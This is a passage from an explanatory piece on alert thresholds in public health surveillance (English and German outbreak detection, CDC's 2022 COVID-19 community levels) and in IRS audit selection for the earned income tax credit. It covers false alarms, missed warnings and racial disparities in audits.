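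1. It collects the counts from comparable weeks. The 1996 version uses the same week of the year and the three weeks on either side of it, for each of the past five years, which makes 35 weeks.
2. It fits a regression, a formula that predicts the count from the date, and includes a trend over time if the data show one.
3. It gives less weight to past weeks with unusually high counts, so that old outbreaks don't pass for normal.
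4. It forecasts the current week's count and calculates an upper limit. If there is no outbreak, the count should exceed this limit only about 0.5% of the time.
5. It compares the real count with the limit.

The result is an exceedance score:

X = (observed − expected) / (limit − expected)

A score of 1 means the count has just reached the limit. The program flags all diseases that score 1 or more and ranks them by score, so epidemiologists see the largest excesses at the top.

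Suppose a strain of salmonella causes an average of nine cases a week at this time of year, and the number varies only by chance. The standard deviation, or the typical distance of counts from the average, is the square root of nine, which is three. The 0.5% limit is about 2.58 standard deviations above the average, at 16.7. If laboratories report 20 cases, the score is (20 − 9) / (16.7 − 9), or about 1.4, and the strain goes on the list. A count of 14 would score only 0.65, too low for the list. The real method also allows for extra variation and for error in the forecast, both of which raise the limit.

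The third step can determine whether an outbreak appears on the list. Suppose three of the 35 past weeks fell during an old outbreak and had 40 cases each. If the program gave those weeks full weight, the expected count would rise to 11.7 and the limit to at least 20.4, so this week's 20 cases would not trigger an alert.

The system also ignores any disease with fewer than five cases in the past four weeks, because a few isolated cases of a rare disease are usually not an outbreak. Of the 2,304 diseases whose history Enki and colleagues examined, 1,345 never reached five cases in any four-week period, so the system could not have flagged them at any time in about twenty years. Staff investigate every case of certain dangerous diseases, whether or not the system flags them.

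### Fifteen false alarms in a quiet week

England's laboratory system covers more than 3,300 organisms. If it tests 3,000 of them in a week with no outbreaks, even a 0.5% error rate should produce about 3,000 × 0.005 = 15 false alarms. Statisticians call this the multiple-testing problem. The chance of a week with no false alarms would be about one in three million.

If ten of the 3,000 diseases have outbreaks and the program catches half, the list has about 20 entries, five of which are real outbreaks. The agency could shorten the list by lowering the error rate. To get only one false alarm every 20 weeks, it would need a rate of about 0.0017%, but this would raise the limit in the salmonella example to 21.4, and the 20 cases would go unnoticed.

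In practice, many diseases are too rare to trigger an alert, but later tests put the 1996 method's error rate for the others above 1.5%, rather than 0.5%, so the expected number of false alerts is about the same. Hulth, Andrews and colleagues (2010), in *Practical usage of computer-supported outbreak detection in five European countries*, reported that the English system typically flagged five to 20 organisms a week. Chance alone could produce a list of about that length. National and regional epidemiologists received the list by email, with graphs of the cases by age and region, and discussed it in a weekly teleconference. The system had found outbreaks, particularly of salmonella, that nobody had otherwise identified, but false signals and late reports limited its usefulness.

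In *An Improved Algorithm for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Surveillance Systems* (2012), Noufaily, Enki and colleagues, including Farrington, concluded that the 1996 method produced too many false alarms mainly because it discounted high past counts too heavily and relied on too few weeks. Their revised method uses every week of the past five years, estimates a separate level for each of ten periods of the year, and always includes a trend. It also changes the criteria for discounting a past week.

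Testing the change was difficult because nobody knows for certain which past weeks contained outbreaks. Enki and colleagues split each disease's real history into a normal background and a series of peaks, moved the peaks forward by a year and recombined the two. They knew where the peaks were, and the data kept the irregular patterns of real diseases. The table compares the 1996 method with the revised version that England uses.

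| | 1996 method | Revised method |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks with a false alarm | 1.63% | 0.87% |
| Outbreaks detected | 57% | 53% |
| Outbreaks detected, weighted by size | 70.7% | 67.3% |
| Average delay for outbreaks of 11 weeks or more | 1.3 weeks | more than 2.4 weeks |

For the 959 diseases common enough to test, this means about eight false alarms a week instead of 16. But the system also misses a few more outbreaks and takes at least a week longer to detect the longest ones.

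Enki and colleagues preferred the revised method because it did better on a single score that combined both kinds of error. The older method scored higher in weeks with an outbreak and the revised one in weeks without, so the result depends on how the score weighs the two errors. Their scoring rule mostly ignores differences between probabilities below 0.9, and they suggest that probabilities above 0.985 might warrant an alarm. An agency that used that threshold would be acting as if a false alarm were about 66 times as bad as a miss. They got the same ranking with a rule that balances the errors at 0.95, which implies a ratio of 19. They did not try a rule that treats a miss as the worse error, although most of the experts in the GPHIN review saw it that way. Their rule does give more weight to weeks with high counts, but it is easier to defend as a way to protect epidemiologists' time than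 as a judgement about harm.

### A hundred alarms a day

England also has a faster system, called syndromic surveillance, which counts symptoms before any laboratory has confirmed a disease. The data come from calls to the NHS 111 telephone line, visits to family doctors during and outside office hours, and visits to emergency departments. A program called RAMMIE tests more than 12,000 series of counts every day and issues an "alarm" if a count is unusual for the time of year or has risen sharply in recent days. Staff call an alarm an "Alert" if they judge it potentially important for public health.

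For *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service* (2019), Lake, Colón-González and colleagues obtained the service's records from August 2013 to October 2015.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Alarms | 67,505 |
| Alarms with second-stage scores | about 570 |
| Alarms that staff decided to monitor | 380 |
| Alerts | 62 |

About one alarm in 1,100 became an Alert. Lake and colleagues describe Alerts as events that need public health action, but the records end with the decision, so they can't show what action followed or whether it helped anyone. The total also includes events that analysts added by hand because they had noticed something the program had not flagged. These made up about 0.1% of the total, roughly the same number as the Alerts.

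Public Health England, the agency that ran the service at the time, scored alarms in two stages. In the first, an analyst gave each alarm up to three points on each of four questions:

- How large is the excess?
- Is the alarm a repeat of a recent one?
- Do several of the data sources show it at the same time?
- Does it run against the national trend?

If the total exceeded a set value, the analyst usually brought in a consultant epidemiologist, who answered four more questions about whether the rise was unusual for the season, clustered in one place, centred on one age group or accompanied by more severe illness. The surveillance service developed the scheme itself to standardise a step that similar services abroad often leave to expert opinion and rarely document.

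The scores guided staff but did not bind them. In the first stage, Alerts averaged 6.81 points and alarms that led to no action averaged 5.04, but some low-scoring alarms still became Alerts. Severity comes up only in the second stage, so an analyst who follows the scores strictly could drop a small rise in a serious illness before considering how serious it is.

Staff recorded a final decision for only 592 of the alarms, and Lake and colleagues counted every blank as "no action". Analysts had entered first-stage scores for 97% of alarms, so they evidently looked at nearly all of them. But the record seldom shows whether someone judged an alarm unimportant or just moved on to the next one.

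RAMMIE raises about as many alarms as chance would produce. The survey by vom Felde genannt Imbusch and colleagues gives its specificity, the share of quiet series for which it correctly raises no alarm, as approximately 99%. With 12,000 series, a 1% error rate gives about 120 false alarms a day, and the service reported around 100 alarms a day. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* reports a precision of 99% for the same program, measured on data with added outbreaks. Both results can hold, presumably because outbreaks were far more common in the test data than on an ordinary day in England. An agency that chose a system based on the test figure would badly underestimate the work of reviewing its alarms.

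Lake and colleagues also tested whether machine learning could take over some of that work. They trained several classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, to predict the decisions staff had made. The simplest classifier was right 99.1% of the time, but always answering "no action" would have been right 99.3% of the time. The simplest classifier labelled 32 of the 62 Alerts correctly, put 22 under "monitor" and dismissed eight. A more cautious classifier labelled only 13 alarms as Alerts and got 11 of them right, but it missed the other 51 Alerts.

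The simplest classifier would have forwarded 864 alarms, including 365 of the 442 that staff had monitored or made Alerts. It would save less labour than it appears to, because its inputs included the analysts' scores, and the most informative input was whether the analyst had called in the consultant. Lake and colleagues recommend such a tool as support for staff, particularly for training new analysts. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether the original decisions were correct, so a classifier that copied them perfectly would also copy any mistakes.

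### German signals and the local health offices

In Germany, local health offices investigate cases and outbreaks and report them through the states to the Robert Koch Institute, the federal institute for infectious disease control. The institute calls its automatic alerts "signals". Its project description, *Signale* (2020), defines a signal as a "statistically unlikely accumulation of cases within a week" and stresses that it is not proof of an outbreak.

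The program chooses a "filter combination", such as one pathogen in one county among women. It then counts the matching cases, estimates how many to expect, and checks the actual count against an upper limit. It repeats this for many combinations. A narrow combination can reveal an outbreak that would not show up in national totals, but every extra combination adds another chance of a false alarm. The choice of combinations also determines which groups of people can trigger a signal of their own.

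For some years, a trained administrative clerk at the institute was the first person to read the signals. Hulth and colleagues (2010) report that the clerk screened spreadsheets of signals each week and notified the responsible epidemiologist when one seemed to need action. The clerk considered the disease, the strength of the signal and whether a local or regional office already knew about the outbreak. In 2002 the institute had built a tool that let users mark a signal as handled so that it would not keep reappearing, but the tool was separate from the main surveillance software and never became part of regular work.

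In *Automatic Outbreak Detection Algorithm versus Electronic Reporting System*, Straetemans, Altmann and colleagues (2008) compared signals from early 2005 to early 2007 with the outbreaks that local offices had reported. They studied outbreaks of at least four cases from two causes of stomach illness, norovirus and the bacterium campylobacter.

| | Campylobacter | Norovirus |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | 781 | 2,801 |
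| Signals that matched a reported outbreak | 50 (6.4%) | 2,115 (75.5%) |
| Reported outbreaks | 118 | 4,309 |
| Reported outbreaks that triggered a signal | 52 (44%) | 2,538 (59%) |

Local offices had little use for signals about their own areas, because they generally found local outbreaks earlier than the program did and had more information about them. Lower Saxony's state health institute had a similar experience with its own system. Hulth and colleagues report that staff at a local health office or laboratory had often already suspected or found the clusters it flagged. The institute still found the signals useful for communication and for supporting decisions.

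The 6.4% is probably too low because the comparison treats the local offices' reports as the truth. A campylobacter outbreak that the program found but the local office overlooked counted as a false alarm. Straetemans and colleagues accept that the reports were probably incomplete and that offices may have been more inclined to investigate norovirus. But campylobacter cases usually occur singly, so many of the signals probably reflected weeks with more unconnected cases than usual.

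The program is likely to be most useful when an outbreak is spread over so many counties that no single office sees more than a few cases. Straetemans and colleagues give two salmonella outbreaks as examples, one from contaminated aniseed and the other from German chocolate. They recommended that the institute concentrate on signals of this kind, and reported that it still had to develop a standard procedure for passing signals on and following them up. By 2020 the institute was providing public health agencies with interactive reports on the previous six weeks, and it invited anyone who wanted them to get in touch.

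The German system now monitors about 30 diseases and produces a weekly report with maps, charts and tables. Vom Felde genannt Imbusch and colleagues, who work at the institute, write that automated systems can generate many signals of varying quality. They call for systematic evaluation of the systems' accuracy and the workload they create in routine practice. The comparison from 2005 to 2007 therefore remains the clearest evidence of how useful German signals are to a local office, though the institute has since changed the method that generates them.

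Another team at the institute watches news and other open sources through EIOS, the WHO platform that GPHIN helps to supply. According to *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* (2026), the officer on duty selects a signal if it meets any of five criteria. Four come from the International Health Regulations and closely resemble GPHIN's four questions. The fifth is high media interest in Germany, so media coverage alone can get an event selected. All the officers on the team then discuss the signal at a daily meeting, and those present decide whether to report it.

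### Outbreaks that the counts leave out

An illness adds to a count only if somebody records it under a code that the system tracks. England's syndromic service used 53 indicators, such as diarrhoea and asthma, and the codes varied between data sources. Lake and colleagues give the example of a child with influenza, who may be recorded as having a fever on the telephone line and an influenza-like illness at the doctor's. Cases from one outbreak can therefore be split between two series without exceeding the limit in either.

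A new disease has no code and no five-year history from which to calculate a limit. *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* (2025) describes how England's health agency had to rebuild the Farrington method around eight weeks of data when COVID-19 arrived. From July 2020 the agency used it to produce daily reports for the teams responsible for 316 local areas. The evaluation found that the forecasts differed from the counts by relatively small errors and that local teams liked the reports, but neither result shows how many of the alerts were correct. The evaluation calls the work a successful proof of concept.

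The COVID-19 version also adjusted for the total number of tests, because laboratory counts depend on how many people get tested as well as on how many are ill. In Lower Saxony, a tuberculosis screening programme at an immigration centre set off a signal, and so did one laboratory's particular interest in the parasite cryptosporidium. But a place that tests few people will look healthy. Adjusting for tests helps to distinguish a rise in disease from a rise in testing, but it requires an agency to know how many tests came back negative, and it can't reveal an outbreak in a town where almost nobody gets tested.

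The method can also miss slow rises, because the revised model includes a trend that allows for steady percentage growth. If a disease grows by 20% a year for five years, from ten cases a week to 25, the program will forecast another 20% and issue no alert as long as the growth continues. This is sensible if the aim is to find sudden outbreaks, but an official who uses the weekly list to see which diseases are getting worse will not find this one on it.

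The revised Farrington method tests each week separately, so it can also miss an outbreak that lasts a few weeks if cases are slightly high each week but never exceed the limit. Zacher and Czogiel (2022), in *Supervised learning using routine surveillance data improves outbreak detection*, tested a machine-learning detector that assumes each county is in either a normal state or an outbreak state. It calculates the probability of an outbreak partly from the previous weeks, so several mildly high weeks can together trigger an alert. They trained it on outbreaks that local offices had reported and tested it on salmonella and campylobacter data from more than 400 German counties between 2010 and 2017.

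The detector outperformed the Robert Koch Institute's existing method on both diseases. When Zacher and Czogiel set the two methods to detect equal numbers of outbreaks, 17% of the detected salmonella outbreaks and 32% of the campylobacter ones were detected by only one of them. Both methods missed many small outbreaks, and most reported outbreaks are small, with only two or three people ill in 73% of the salmonella outbreaks and 83% of the campylobacter ones. Zacher and Czogiel argue that such outbreaks pose little threat to public health, which is reasonable for common stomach infections but would be less so for a rare infection whose first two cases might share a source that is still on sale.

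If local offices rarely investigate a certain kind of outbreak, a detector trained on reported outbreaks will have few examples of it and will tend to classify weeks when it occurs as normal. This would be hard for outsiders to check, because legal restrictions prevent the researchers from publishing the outbreak data.

Vom Felde genannt Imbusch and colleagues found automated outbreak detection in seven of the 26 countries they studied, although all 21 institutes that answered their survey said they would act on a signal. Fifteen of the 21 named a lack of lasting funding and resources as an obstacle. Sweden had a working system in 2010 but had not restored it after upgrading its surveillance software in 2022. As with GPHIN's uninstalled fixes, an IT change had altered what officials could see. The Dutch institute still has an automated system, but its dashboard runs the calculations only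 when somebody opens it.

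## How a change of thresholds redrew the US COVID-19 map

On 25 February 2022, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed how it rated the COVID-19 risk in each county. The old rule put more than 97% of counties in the two highest categories, where CDC advised everyone to wear a mask indoors in public. For the same week, the new rule put only 37.3% of counties, with 28.2% of the population, in the category that carried this advice.

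The English and German systems compare each count with a forecast, so their limits change with the data. CDC used the same cut-offs for every county in every week. It also published them, which makes this change much easier to follow than the one at GPHIN.

### One county under both rules

CDC introduced the old measure, "community transmission", in September 2020, before vaccines were available. It combined the number of new cases with test positivity, the share of laboratory tests for the virus that come back positive. If the two fell into different categories, the higher one applied. CDC's *Indicators for Monitoring COVID-19 Community Levels* (2022), the slides that accompanied the change, gives the cut-offs for both measures.

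| Old rule: community transmission | Low | Moderate | Substantial | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cases per 100,000 people in a week | 0–9 | 10–49 | 50–99 | 100 or more |
| Test positivity | under 5% | 5–7.9% | 8–9.9% | 10% or more |

The new measure, "community levels", uses whichever of two hospital figures gives the higher level. The case count only determines which cut-offs apply to those figures.

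| New rule: community levels | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fewer than 200 weekly cases per 100,000** | | | |
| New COVID-19 admissions per 100,000 in a week | under 10 | 10–19.9 | 20 or more |
| Staffed beds occupied by COVID-19 patients | under 10% | 10–14.9% | 15% or more |
| **200 or more weekly cases per 100,000** | | | |
| New COVID-19 admissions per 100,000 in a week | – | under 10 | 10 or more |
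| Staffed beds occupied by COVID-19 patients | – | under 10% | 10% or more |

Under the old rule, a county with 150 weekly cases per 100,000, 8 admissions per 100,000 and 6% of its beds occupied by COVID-19 patients would be "high" on cases alone, whatever its test positivity. Under the new rule it would be "low", because it has fewer than 200 cases per 100,000 and both hospital figures are under 10. If cases rose to 200 and the hospital figures stayed the same, it would become "medium". Cases alone could not make it "high", even at 5,000 per 100,000.

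Counties like this were common. CDC's analysis found that 100 weekly cases per 100,000 people corresponded to 6 to 10 hospital admissions per 100,000 and to COVID-19 patients occupying 3–4% of beds. A typical county that had just reached "high" under the old rule would therefore be "low" under the new one.

Many rural counties have no hospital, so CDC calculated hospital admissions and beds for health service areas, groups of one or more counties whose residents mostly use the same hospitals. A county's rating could therefore rise because of admissions from a neighboring county.

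### The map on six dates

CDC applied the new rule to earlier stages of the pandemic. The table shows the share of counties in the old rule's top two categories and the share in the new rule's top category.

| Date | Stage of the pandemic | Old rule: substantial or high | New rule: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March 2021 | after the winter wave | 68.8% | 10.6% |
| 30 July 2021 | Delta variant rising | 79.5% | 30.1% |
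| 3 September 2021 | Delta peak | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| 5 November 2021 | between Delta and Omicron | 88.0% | 40.1% |
| 15 January 2022 | Omicron peak | 99.7% | 96.5% |
| 24 February 2022 | Omicron waning | over 97% | 37.3% |

The old rule put at least two-thirds of counties in its top two categories on every date, so by 2021 it barely distinguished a lull from a peak. The new rule did distinguish them, which is the best argument for it. But on 30 July 2021, with Delta spreading, it would have placed 57.7% of Americans in "low" counties, and five weeks later 64.7% in "high" ones. The old rule had 87.4% of people in its top two categories that July, but it also had 81.3% there in March, so most people would not have taken the July figure as a new warning.

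The date of the switch also affected how dramatic it looked. At the press briefing, Greta Massetti of CDC's COVID-19 team said that under the new rule, only about a third of counties would have been "low" or "medium" a week earlier (CDC, 2022). About two-thirds would still have been "high" if CDC had switched then.

### What depended on the rating

CDC had advised wearing masks indoors in counties with "substantial" or "high" transmission since the summer of 2021, according to WHYY's *CDC says Americans can now go unmasked in many parts of the country*. It had also recommended masks in all schools, whatever the local rating. On 25 February 2022, it limited its recommendation that everyone wear masks, including in schools, to "high" counties. In "medium" counties, it advised people at high risk to ask their doctor about precautions. By August 2022, it was advising high-risk people in those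 counties to wear a mask.

The advice had no legal force of its own, but some local governments had attached rules to it. A *Los Angeles Times* reporter at the briefing pointed out that Los Angeles County had tied its mask mandate to CDC's old recommendations. Tying a rule to federal advice lets a county avoid having to debate thresholds, but it also lets a federal agency change the rule's effect without any local decision.

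The new rating could also bring mandates back. In July 2022 Los Angeles County's public health director, Barbara Ferrer, announced that the county had entered the "high" tier and that a mandate was being prepared. *Bringing Back a Mask Mandate in Los Angeles County is Unjustified* (2022), an op-ed republished by the USC Schaeffer Center, countered that the county wasn't in that tier.

Elsewhere the rating seems to have had little effect. The epidemiologist Justin Feldman, quoted in the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Pretty Extreme*, said that counties had repeatedly reached "high" without mask mandates following. Lowering the cut-offs would not have helped in those places, because officials were already ignoring the alerts.

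CDC told hospitals and nursing homes to keep using the old measure, so for a while the county in the example was "high" for a nurse at work and "low" for the same nurse in a supermarket. CDC later made masks optional in health care too, unless community transmission was high. The Hastings Center's *The CDC's Misguided Medical Masking Policy* criticised this change for putting some patients at risk.

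### CDC's reasons

CDC had changed the system's objective as well as its thresholds. The old measure tracked the spread of the virus, while the new one was meant to track severe illness and the strain on hospitals. CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, said that fewer infections led to hospitalization because over 200 million people had completed a first course of vaccine and millions more had been infected. Case counts do not separate mild from severe illness, and they had become less complete because people rarely reported home test results.

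Some reporters at the briefing questioned the new measure's objective. One, from San Jose, said his readers mostly wanted to know how to avoid catching and spreading COVID-19, while the measure was about strain on the health system. Walensky replied that anyone could still look up local case numbers and wear a mask. Another asked about people who had never gone to hospital but remained ill for months. Walensky acknowledged that the levels did not account for them. Such a patient adds at most one case to the count, and cases alone can't make a county "high".

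CDC also left out several signals that might have given earlier warning. It required every indicator to cover all counties, which ruled out emergency department visits (the national system covered 71% of departments) and virus levels in wastewater, though local officials could add these if they had the data. It dropped measures of how fast cases or admissions were rising because the public might find them hard to interpret. These choices are defensible for a national map that people must be able to read and compare, but without trend measures, 12 admissions per 100,000 counted the same whether the number had just doubled or halved.

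CDC's *Indicators for Monitoring COVID-19 Community Levels and Making Public Health Recommendations* (2022), a scientific brief first published a week after the change, describes how the agency tested its cut-offs on data from March 2021 to January 2022. The agency measured how often, when two counties had different levels, the one with the higher level had the worse outcome three weeks later. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect measure 1. For deaths, the old measure scored 0.60–0.61 and early versions of the new one scored 0.63–0.65, a small gain. The gain was larger for hospital outcomes, as one would expect of a measure built from hospital data.

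Those early versions had four levels. In individual discussions with CDC, state and local health officials, infectious disease specialists and hospital administrators agreed that the cut-offs matched their experience but strongly recommended three levels, so CDC repeated the test with three.

The repeated test did not show which of the candidate cut-offs was best, because their average scores all fell between 0.79 and 0.81. According to the brief's text, CDC selected the set with the lower cut-offs for occupied beds, 5% and 10%, but the rule it published uses 10% and 15%. Both sets averaged 0.81, but the example county, with 6% of its beds occupied, would be "medium" under the lower cut-offs and "low" under the published ones.

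Politics may have influenced the timing. Two weeks before the change, Axios' *CDC recommends indoor mask use even as states lift COVID restrictions* (2022) reported that Walensky was still recommending masks in high-transmission areas while states were dropping their mandates. A *Chicago Tribune* reporter asked whether CDC was following the governors. Walensky said that the agency had been considering hospital measures for some time and that its guidance would coincide with many of the governors' phased dates. City Journal's *Leading from Behind* complained that CDC had moved too late. Walensky's explanation doesn't rule out political pressure, since an agency can have a good reason for a change and still be hurried into it.

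### A late trigger

People go to hospital some days after they become infected, so a rule based on admissions responds later than one based on cases. In KFF Health News' *The CDC's New Guidelines on Covid Risk and Masking Send Confounding Signals*, Joshua Salomon, a professor of health policy at Stanford, said the new guidance had "a very late trigger". He and Alyssa Bilinski of Brown University had looked at the Delta and Omicron waves and found that, as a rough rule, deaths reached three per million people a day, or about 1,000 nationally, 21 days after most states became "high". Many of the people who would die by then were probably already infected when the rating changed, too late for masks to prevent their infections.

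Salomon and Bilinski published a fuller evaluation in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* later in 2022, using admission thresholds to predict high death rates. Lower thresholds had higher sensitivity, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *The CDC implements a community level metrics program to inform COVID-19 policy*. The CDC's thresholds had higher precision and specificity, so they raised fewer false alarms. Which set is better depends on whether a health officer is more concerned about missed warnings or false alarms.

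In *Adaptive metrics for an evolving pandemic*, Bilinski, Salomon and Hatfield (2023) made that preference an explicit part of the rule. They tried to predict whether a state or county would have more than one weekly COVID-19 death per 100,000 people three weeks later. They based that threshold on the peak of a severe season of influenza and respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of chest infections. They also tested a threshold of two deaths, which is close to the national rate in Salomon's rule of thumb.

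They then scored each rule with three sets of weights. "Neutral" weights count misses and false alarms equally, "better safe than sorry" weights count a miss as twice as bad as a false alarm, and "don't cry wolf" weights count a false alarm as twice as bad as a miss. For states in the last nine months of 2021, with the bar at one death, CDC's levels scored 64% with neutral weights, 53% with "better safe than sorry" and 76% with "don't cry wolf".

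Those three scores imply that misses made up about 34% of all state-weeks (weighted by population) and false alarms only 1–2%. High mortality followed in 68% of state-weeks, so the levels had a sensitivity of about 50% and a specificity of about 95%. Rating every state "high" every week would have been right more often, at 68%, but the map would not have distinguished between states or weeks.

Predicting one death per 100,000 is a demanding test for CDC's levels, because the agency never designed them for that. Bilinski and colleagues object that CDC didn't choose the cut-offs to match any particular death rate, which makes it hard to know what "high" was supposed to mean. With a threshold of two deaths per 100,000, the levels compared better with other fixed rules in 2021 but worse in 2022.

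### Thresholds that move with the death rate

Bilinski and colleagues also proposed a rule that retunes itself every week. It works as follows:

1. Take the most recent weeks for which the deaths three weeks later are already known. In the basic version there are four of them.
2. Fit a regression that estimates the probability of high mortality from a place's earlier admissions, and from other indicators if wanted.
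3. Apply the regression to this week's admissions.
4. Rate the place "high" if the probability exceeds a cut-off set by the chosen weights.

As with fraudulent claims, the cut-off depends on the relative weight given to misses and false alarms. It is one-half for neutral weights, one-third for "better safe than sorry" and two-thirds for "don't cry wolf". A state with a 40% chance of high mortality would therefore be rated "high" only under "better safe than sorry", which treats a miss as worse than a false alarm.

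The table shows how often each kind of rule classified states correctly, using neutral weights and a cutoff of one death. Bilinski and colleagues chose the best fixed thresholds using the 2021 data and tested them on the 2022 data.

| Rule | April–December 2021 | January–September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| CDC's community levels | 64% | 71% |
| Best fixed thresholds | 83–87% | 45–68% |
| Adaptive thresholds | 86–89% | 77–83% |

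The fixed thresholds failed because the link between admissions and deaths changed. A threshold of five weekly admissions per 100,000 was the most accurate of those compared in three of the six quarters, with over 90% accuracy for states. In the second and third quarters of 2022 it was the least accurate, at less than 50%. Admissions rose that summer but deaths stayed lower than in earlier waves, so a threshold that had worked very well in 2021 was producing mostly false alarms.

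Adaptive thresholds outperformed CDC's levels by about 12 percentage points for states and six for counties. Adaptive rules that used only admissions and the current death rate did as well as those that also used cases and beds, so health departments could collect less data. In simulations, the method gave no benefit when the link between admissions and deaths was stable, and it did worse than fixed thresholds when waves were extremely sharp. It also needs prompt death counts, and many counties had begun to report deaths less often.

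Bilinski and colleagues, whose work CDC partly funded, warn that their rule is a "fire alarm" for a surge that has already begun. It can't predict the next surge, so it doesn't solve the problem of late alerts. The rule may also set its threshold too high after a successful warning. If a "high" rating led people to take precautions and deaths fell, the regression would link that number of admissions to fewer deaths, and the rule would require more admissions for a "high" rating next time.

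An adaptive rule would have changed the map gradually over the winter of 2022, with no announcement in February. Officials would still have had to choose which outcome to predict and how serious a miss would be, but they could have recorded those choices once and defended them. A school board, though, could not have known in advance how many admissions would bring masks back. Even under CDC's fixed cut-offs, Mokhtar, Parpia and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluation of the US Definitions for Coronavirus Disease 2019 Community Risk Levels* that ratings changed often, and that other formulas could make them more stable without predicting any worse.

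After the federal health emergency ended in May 2023, CDC stopped collecting national case counts and rated counties by hospital admissions alone. It kept fixed cut-offs of 10 and 20 admissions per 100,000 people, which it had chosen using data that ended in January 2022. The CDC (2023) map for the week ending 16 December still used those cut-offs and showed 202 counties, or about 6%, in the top category.

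## Which tax returns the United States flags for audit

Americans claimed the earned income tax credit (EITC), a payment to low-paid workers, on about 28 million tax returns for 2014. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited 408,000 of these returns, or 1.4%. Returns with an EITC claim made up 19% of all returns but just over half of the audits.

Unlike the CDC with its COVID-19 map, the IRS keeps its selection criteria confidential, because taxpayers who knew them could adjust their returns to avoid an audit. Outsiders know about them mainly from official reports and a research team that had access to IRS records.

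The size of the credit depends on earnings and the number of children. For 2014 the maximum ran from $496 for a worker without children to $6,143 for one with three or more. The credit is refundable, so the government pays it even to claimants who owe no tax. A qualifying child must be a relative, live with the claimant for more than half the year and generally be under 19. Officials estimate that about a quarter of the money goes to people who are not entitled to it, often because the rules are complicated.

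### From a claim to an audit letter

Two provisions of a 1997 tax law led to the Dependent Database, the system that selects most of these audits. According to an IRS privacy assessment, one provided money to reduce errors and fraud in the EITC, and the other let the agency use a federal registry of child support orders. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, describes how selection works:

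1. Planners decide how many audits of each type to open every month. Their planning program takes account of staff hours and can pursue four goals: more money recovered, fewer audits that change nothing, shorter audits and more replies from taxpayers.
2. The database applies a set of rules to each return. A return may trigger a rule if somebody else has claimed the same child, or if the claim conflicts with child support or birth records.
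3. A scoring model estimates how likely an audit is to change each return that triggered a rule.
4. The IRS ranks these returns by score and opens audits from the top until it has filled the planned workload.

The cut-off for sending a letter is the score of the last return that fits into the workload, so it varies with staffing, as in the benefits office example. In 2021 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the IRS's watchdog, reported that processing limits kept the agency from giving priority to certain high-risk EITC claims.

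The scoring model in use from 2009 to 2024 had a flaw in how it ranked returns. It had 44 rules that predicted a change to the return, each with a confidence value, and it based the score on both the total of the values and the number of rules triggered. GAO found that one return could trigger all the same rules as another, plus others, and still get a lower score. Averaging the values would have this effect. If a return triggers a rule with a value of 0.9, also triggering one with a value of 0.5 lowers its average from 0.9 to 0.7.

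Nearly all EITC audits take place by mail. The IRS asks for proof, such as evidence that a child lives with the claimant, and usually withholds the credit until the audit ends. Between 2017 and 2022, 25% to 36% of audits selected through the Dependent Database closed because the taxpayer did not reply. When a taxpayer does not reply to a pre-refund audit, the IRS keeps the money and records a "change", as it does when it finds an error.

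Unanswered letters affect the agency's main measure of the system, the no-change rate, which is the share of audits that leave the return as it was. Suppose the IRS sends 100 letters, 60 people turn out to have made errors, 10 prove their claims and 30 do not answer. The no-change rate is 10%. If half of the 30 were entitled to the credit, the IRS has audited 25 people with correct claims. The agency uses the results of old audits to plan new ones, so GAO warned that the IRS might be selecting people who are unlikely to answer instead of people who are likely to be wrong. IRS officials replied that earlier research had not found many eligible people among those who did not respond. They also said their own research had found Black taxpayers less likely to respond than others.

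### Estimating audit rates by race

Taxpayers do not report their race on tax returns, and the IRS does not use race or place of residence to select audits. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues nevertheless found a large racial disparity in audits (*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025). The team included IRS and Treasury researchers and released a first version as a working paper in January 2023.

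They estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighborhood. Suppose a woman's first name is three times as common among Black Americans as among others, her surname is twice as common, and Black Americans are four times as likely as others to live in her neighborhood. Black people make up about 12% of the population, so the odds start at 12 to 88. Multiplying the odds by 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 gives 288 to 88, or a 77% probability that she is Black. The calculation assumes the three clues are independent within each racial group, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

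The team then estimated the gap in audit rates in two ways. One method counts this woman as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one. It tends to understate the gap, because each group includes some people who belong in the other. The other method fits a straight line to the audit rates of people with different probabilities, then compares the line's values at 0% and 100%. It tends to overstate the gap, because names and neighborhoods are also related to things like poverty, which may affect audits too. Elzayn and colleagues tested both methods on about 2.5 million tax records that they matched to North Carolina voter files, where people state their own race. The first method understated the gap and the second overstated it, as expected, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

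For 2014, the lower estimate is that the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of other taxpayers, and the higher estimate is 1.71% and 0.36%. By these estimates, Black taxpayers faced 2.9 to 4.7 times the audit rate of other taxpayers. The gap was similar in the other years studied between 2010 and 2018.

Black taxpayers claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) more often, but this explains only part of the racial gap in audit rates. Among people who claimed the credit, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. Among people who did not, the gap was no more than 0.18 percentage points. Adjusting for either income or family type alone reduced the gap among claimants by only about 17%, and adjusting for both, along with use of a tax preparer, reduced it by about 28%. The gap was widest among unmarried men who claimed dependents, with an audit rate for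 Black men more than four percentage points higher than for other men.

### What unflagged returns cannot show

One possible explanation is that Black claimants owed more. Ordinary audit results can't test this, because they cover only the returns the system selected. A model trained on those results could have the same weakness as the German detector that learned from reported outbreaks, with few examples of errors that examiners seldom look for, such as hidden business income. Economists call this the selective labels problem, because only the selected cases get a label of "correct" or "wrong".

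The IRS audits some returns at random through its National Research Program, which examined roughly 13,500 to 15,500 returns a year from 2010 to 2014, about 2% of audited returns. The program draws a random sample from each of several groups of taxpayers, and examiners check almost every line of the returns. Because the IRS knows each return's chance of selection, it can scale the results up to all taxpayers.

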